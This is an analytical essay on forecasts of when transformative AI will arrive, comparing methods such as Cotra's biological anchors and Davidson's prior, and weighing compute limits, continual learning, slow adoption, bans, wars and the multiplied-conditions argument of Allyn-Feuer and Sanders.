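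This is a good answer to anyone who treats correlation as a sign of error, but it doesn't make the number of people who agree a good measure of the evidence. If ten people read one convincing report, they may all be right to believe it, but together they have little more evidence than the report itself. The strength of that evidence depends on how good the report is, which we can't judge from their agreement.

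### The methods that share the least

The pairs below run roughly from most to least connected. Davidson's figures here come from counting calendar years, a method that uses none of Cotra's or Carlsmith's numbers.

| Pair | What they share | Chance by 2100 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky and Cotra's model | He relied on it heavily, and they influenced each other | 67% and 78% | 11 points |
| Samotsvety and Cotra's model | The forecasters already took her model into account | 81% and 78% | 3 points |
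| Growth modes and Davidson's prior | Similar reasoning applied to different data | 21% and 18% | 3 points |
| 2016 survey and Cotra's model | Both followed the early successes of deep learning | 70% and 78% | 8 points |
| Cotra's model and Davidson's prior | Their authors' employer, but no important inputs | 78% and 18% | 60 points |
| 2016 survey and Davidson's prior | Almost nothing | 70% and 18% | 52 points |

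The most nearly independent pairs of methods disagree the most, partly because of how the methods work. Davidson deliberately left out the evidence about AI that Cotra and the researchers used. We should expect a large gap whether that evidence is strong or they overrated it, so the gap doesn't show who is right. The case for a high probability therefore has to come from the evidence about AI itself, not from the number of forecasters who accept it.

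The survey and Cotra's model are the best example of fairly independent methods that agree. The respondents couldn't have read her report, and she calculated her figure without using theirs. If the two methods' errors were fully independent, each would need to multiply the odds by only about 2.8 to raise the probability from 20% to two thirds, which is a modest factor for good evidence. But the survey's figure falls below 50% when the question is about every occupation, which would justify a smaller increase.

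## What could make all the forecasts wrong together?

Most forecasts of transformative AI this century assume that compute will keep growing quickly, that current methods or modest improvements on them will be enough, and that no war or government will stop the work. Forecasts of a transformed society also assume that people will put capable AI to use within a few decades. A mistake in any of these assumptions would affect many forecasts at once.

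### How long compute can keep growing

OpenAI increased its computing power about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, partly by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the AI compute operating at the end of 2025. If both companies keep quadrupling their compute each year while the world total triples, they will use about 80% of the total within five years. After that, their compute can grow only about as fast as the total.

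Growing the total fourfold a year would soon cost too much. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI estimates that this spending would have to more than double every year to sustain that growth, even as chips get cheaper. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would pass $8 trillion in 2030 and $64 trillion in 2033, which is about half of the world's current annual output. That could happen only if AI had already made the economy grow much faster. Companies are also running short of their own cash. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the largest cloud companies' capital spending would overtake their operating cash flow by the end of the year.

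Electricity may run short before money does. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* describes a 2025 projection that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need two million chips, $200 billion and nine gigawatts of power, about the output of nine large nuclear reactors. Bigger sites also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* cites Meta's Hyperion data centre, which will use more than 1.5 gigawatts and has a lead time of four to five years. The longer the lead time, the more a company has to spend on new data centres before it knows whether the last ones paid off.

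Even so, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that current trends in compute, investment and energy can feasibly continue until 2030. Growth has slowed since 2023, though. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI.

*Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, an older Epoch AI analysis, found that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be possible by 2030. If better algorithms keep tripling what each FLOP can achieve every year, such a run would achieve as much as about 10^34 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, or a third of the median for Cotra's medium-horizon anchor. Her caps on algorithmic progress would lower that figure. If compute growth slowed around 2030, developers would therefore already have enough compute according to some of her anchors but not others.

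To see how this would affect the arrival date, suppose transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving in each year from 2027 to 2030, while compute grows quickly, and a 1% chance in each year after that.

| Period | Chance of arrival if growth slows after 2030 | Chance of arrival if the annual chance stays at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2030 | 34% | 34% |
| 2031–2050 | 12% | 58% |
| 2051–2100 | 21% | 8% |
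| After 2100 or never | 32% | Less than 0.1% |

With the slowdown, the century probability is about two thirds, the same as Karnofsky's, but half of that probability falls within the next four years. The median date moves from 2033 to about 2057. If transformative AI hadn't arrived by the end of 2030, it would have only about an even chance of arriving later this century.

The fall from 10% to 1% is probably too steep if only compute growth slows. Chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. If spending stayed constant and algorithms kept improving at their recent rate, effective compute would still grow about fourfold a year instead of 11-fold, which is more than half the old pace in orders of magnitude. But researchers need compute for experiments, so algorithmic progress might slow too. If it fell to the 30% a year that Cotra assumed, effective compute would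 grow at about a fifth of the old pace. Cutting the annual chance by the same proportion, from 10% to 2%, gives a century probability of 84%. An annual chance of 0.5% would give 54%.

Some forecasters give distributions with an early peak and a long tail. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives a median date of 2038 for transformative AI, with an 80% interval from three to 100 years away. This leaves a 10% chance that it arrives even later, well after 2100.

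### A missing ingredient

Current AI models learn mainly during training and usually start each new task with the same parameters, whereas a new employee gets better at a job over months of doing it. Some forecasters think the ability to keep learning, often called continual learning, is the main thing AI still lacks. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, for example, forecasts when AI will learn on the job as easily and quickly as a person in any white-collar role. Forethought gives his median date as 2032.

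Epoch AI tested this ability in July 2026 by having leading models play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers, 30 times. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* reports that the models didn't improve over the 30 games and scored far below expert players. The lack of improvement is more worrying than the low scores, because a more capable model might start with a higher score without being better at learning.

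AI also needs far more experience than people do to learn, as OpenAI's Dota system did. OpenAI could run Dota games quickly on computers, but many jobs are hard to simulate. In the comments on *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, one of the paper's authors pointed out that self-driving cars were learning more slowly than human teenagers despite massive investment. Simulated roads differ from real ones, and companies have to pay people to judge many of the cars' mistakes. An AI that learns from the consequences of its actions may also have to wait for those consequences, however many chips it has.

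AI's results in mathematics in 2026 are good evidence against the claim that current methods can't produce new ideas. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and Wiblin also lists an OpenAI model's disproof of a central conjecture in discrete geometry. Nobody could have found these results just by looking up an answer. But they are much weaker evidence that AI can learn an unfamiliar job, because a computer can check a proof and a mathematician doesn't need to know how a particular office works.

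Research on AI itself is a better test because it includes choosing questions and learning from failed experiments. METR's finding that AI had sped up Anthropic's progress suggests that current methods can already do much of this work. But *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports that when AI agents conducted open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. The two results are compatible if AI speeds up research mainly by doing the parts that people have already specified.

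AI may not need to learn as people do. A company can train its next model on the combined experience of thousands of copies of the current one, which it can't do with human workers. Christiano thought AI was much worse than people at learning quickly but would probably transform the world well before it caught up. He also argued that finding one task AI can't do proves little about its economic effect. People can't do many things that AI does easily, and the human economy has grown anyway.

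How much a missing ingredient would lower the century probability depends on how long it would take to find. Ord notes that nine years earlier there were no large language models, or even transformers, the type of neural network behind them. If AI can change that much in nine years, a missing ingredient would have to be exceptionally hard to find to delay transformative AI beyond 2100. Having to find one would be a much more serious problem for a forecast of 2027.

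### Slow use of capable AI

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and consider it a transformative technology. But they argue that people and organisations will change more slowly than AI, and that this will determine how fast society changes. Narayanan and Kapoor had made a similar argument in April 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, where they counted even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

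Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may discover drugs much faster, but clinical trials would still take years because of safety risks and regulation. They leave open that this could change, and want researchers to ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the tests and how regulators could work differently.

If society is slow to respond to capable AI, that lowers forecasts of social change but not forecasts of what AI can do. If society takes 40 years to change after capable AI arrives, it will have changed by 2100 only if the AI arrives by 2060. Karnofsky put the chance of capable AI at about 50% by 2060 and two thirds by 2100, so a 40-year delay would remove about 17 percentage points from a forecast of social change by 2100. The delay matters less if capable AI arrives in the 2030s, since even slow institutions would have decades to adapt.

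A common reply is that AI could automate its own deployment. Earlier technologies spread slowly in part because people had to redesign workplaces and learn new skills. A sufficiently capable AI could connect itself to a company's software, learn the company's procedures and train its staff. New companies could also use AI from the start and take business from older ones. The argument is strong when applied to office work, where the AI needs little new equipment. It is weaker where the law requires a human decision or where a test takes a fixed amount of time, as in a drug trial.

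Narayanan (2026) accepts part of this argument in *What will be left for us to work on?* He defended the "normal technology" view "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example from recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Even then, he thought no single laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a 2025 workshop, some experts see AI's growing role in research as a path to rapid acceleration, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

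Automating AI research might not produce that acceleration, because adding researchers doesn't always speed up research. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, imagines engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. They couldn't do it in ten minutes, however many of them there were, because they would have to try one improvement and see what happened before trying the next. Similarly, if a tenth of a research project has to happen in sequence, extra researchers can never make it more than ten times faster.

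Better tools can raise this limit. An accurate simulator of the factory, for example, would let engineers test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology and distinguishes three cases:

- If it improves at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, standard models of an intelligence explosion still hold.
- If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology as a whole, the explosion still happens, only later.
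- If it improves just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate but not keep raising it.

Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion, but says that hardly anyone has studied how fast this kind of technology improves. This uncertainty is a good reason to doubt precise dates for superintelligence, but only a weak reason to doubt transformative AI this century, because automated research could still be considerably faster than human research in all three cases.

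### Wars, bans and pauses

Some forecasts, including the AI Futures Project's November 2026 dates and the surveyed researchers' dates for machines doing every task, assume that nothing will seriously interrupt or slow AI development. The LEAP panel's 80% chance of AGI by 2100 is not conditional on this, so it should already allow for wars and bans.

One can turn a conditional forecast into an unconditional one with this formula:

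**P = (1 − d) × A + d × B**

- P is the unconditional probability of arrival by some date.
- d is the chance of a major interruption.
- A is the probability of arrival without an interruption.
- B is the probability of arrival despite one.

Suppose the chance of an interruption is 30%. If AI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2035 without an interruption and a 10% chance with one, the overall probability is 45%. For 2100, the chances might be 90% without an interruption and 60% with one, since development could resume, which gives an overall probability of 81%. The risk of an interruption lowers the forecast by 15 points for 2035 but only nine for 2100. If the interruption were a lasting ban that cut the 60% to 20%, the overall probability for 2100 would be 69%.

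The proposals made in 2026 would have very different effects. More than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies have signed *Pacing the frontier*, according to Wiblin. The statement calls for an international effort to develop the tools needed to manage the speed of AI development. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Even ten waits of 90 days would add only two and a half years, which could easily make a forecast for 2027 wrong but would hardly change one for 2100.

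A ban could matter much more. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. Congress has not passed it. To prevent transformative AI this century, a ban would have to bind other countries too and last for more than 70 years. It would also get harder to enforce as chips improved. If chips kept getting 30% more cost-effective each year, a training run that costs $10 billion today would cost about $50 million in 20 years. A treaty that also restricted chips could slow this fall in cost.

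Stopping AI research around the world for decades is much harder than interrupting the use of existing models, which governments can do quickly. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* recounts that in 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models, and that the company disabled them for every customer within hours.

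War could interrupt AI development even if no one intended it to. Ord suggests that China may have invaded Taiwan by 2035, which would cut off the West's biggest source of chips. Other countries could eventually build replacement factories, so a war over Taiwan would probably delay transformative AI by years rather than prevent it this century. A war that destroyed much of the world economy could delay it for far longer.

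### Ten conditions multiplied together

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) combined several of these doubts into one calculation. Their target was AI that could do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, which is much harder to reach than Karnofsky's target. They estimated a probability for each of ten conditions and multiplied the probabilities.

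| Condition | Probability by 2043 |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than people | 40% |
| AI equivalent to one person costs less than $25 an hour to run | 16% |
| Companies produce cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail development | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% |
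| Wars don't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* multiplies the probabilities of a series of conditions, and commenters objected that these conditions are correlated. Progress in algorithms, for example, would encourage companies to build more chip factories. The authors agreed, but replied that they had already allowed for this. They estimated each probability assuming that the earlier conditions hold, and said their estimate for chips would otherwise have been far below 46%. Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct, but they are hard to estimate because it is hard to imagine a world in which all the earlier conditions hold.

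Christiano made the more damaging objection that most of the conditions aren't strictly necessary. Better algorithms can make up for expensive chips, and a war may delay progress but still leave enough time before 2043. He compared the calculation to adding five random numbers that each have an even chance of being above average. The chance that all five are above average is 1 in 32, but the chance that their sum is above average is one half. Conditional probabilities don't fix this, because the calculation still counts a shortfall in one area as a failure even when success in another could make up for it.

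Leaving out other routes can also greatly lower such a small estimate. If AI had a 5% chance of reaching the target by a route that didn't need all ten conditions, the total would be about 5.4%, more than 13 times the original estimate.

The authors defended their numbers as modest, since none of the ten is below 16% or above 95%. But when every condition must hold, moderate doubts about each can make it nearly certain that the result won't happen. Ten conditions at 80% each give 11%, and ten at 90% give 35%. Christiano and the authors agreed that much of their disagreement came from how quickly they expected AI to improve itself, which affects nearly every condition.

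The condition about running costs now looks far too pessimistic, at least for mental work. It depended on a very high estimate of the brain's computing power, which Christiano interpreted as 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP per second, compared with the 10^15 that Cotra used. An H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, does about 10^15 FLOP per second. At the end of 2025, the world was running AI chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s, under one of Epoch AI's assumptions about installation times. If the high estimate for the brain were right, all those chips together could do the work of at most about 160 people. Companies were already using them to serve hundreds of millions of users, although most of what those users asked for was much easier than a whole job.

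The conditions about chips and algorithms also look more likely to be met, given how much companies now spend on chips and power and AI's recent progress in software and mathematics. The evidence on learning is mixed, and it is still unclear when cheap robots will be able to do most physical work. Regulation has become a more serious possibility. Raising the probability for algorithms to 90%, and those for running costs and chips to 80%, while leaving the others unchanged, gives about 5%. That is still low, but it is 13 times the original result and doesn't include other routes.

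Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's framework gave 41% when applied to 2100. This is about twice Davidson's 20%, even though their target also requires robots and their calculation probably exaggerates how many things have to go right. So while their argument against early dates sounds strong, it gives little reason to think that transformative AI is unlikely this century.

### Errors in the other direction

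Forecasters may also share assumptions that make their dates too late. The Metaculus forecast of the time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about five within five years, according to a graph reproduced by Forethought. People with long timelines used to expect AGI in 30 years or more, and many now expect it in 10 or 20. Not every forecaster has moved to earlier dates, and Kokotajlo's moved later between 2023 and early 2026. But such a large overall shift suggests that many forecasters made the same mistake.

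One shared error could be assuming that AI will contribute little to its own development. Cotra's original model left this feedback out, and the past trends that many forecasters extend mostly come from years when people did nearly all the research. The limits on parallel work that Trammell describes might weaken the feedback, but he also describes ways AI could speed up research without more researchers. For example, AI systems could improve their judgement about experiments much faster than people can, and presumably wouldn't leave a company to start a competitor.

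The definitions can also make transformative AI seem further away than it is. Survey questions about AI doing every task set a higher bar than transformative AI, as does Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's condition about robots. AI that automated research could make discoveries that lead to cheaper robots. Christiano thought automating research would radically shorten the time to AGI. If he is right, forecasts that treat robots as a separate obstacle give dates that are too late.

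A slowdown in compute growth might also delay AI less than the yearly example suggests, because developers would still have the chips they had already bought. If the brain does 10^15 FLOP per second, the AI chips operating at the end of 2025 could do as much computation as about 16 million brains. If researchers found a much more efficient way to use those chips, transformative AI could arrive in a year when compute barely grew.
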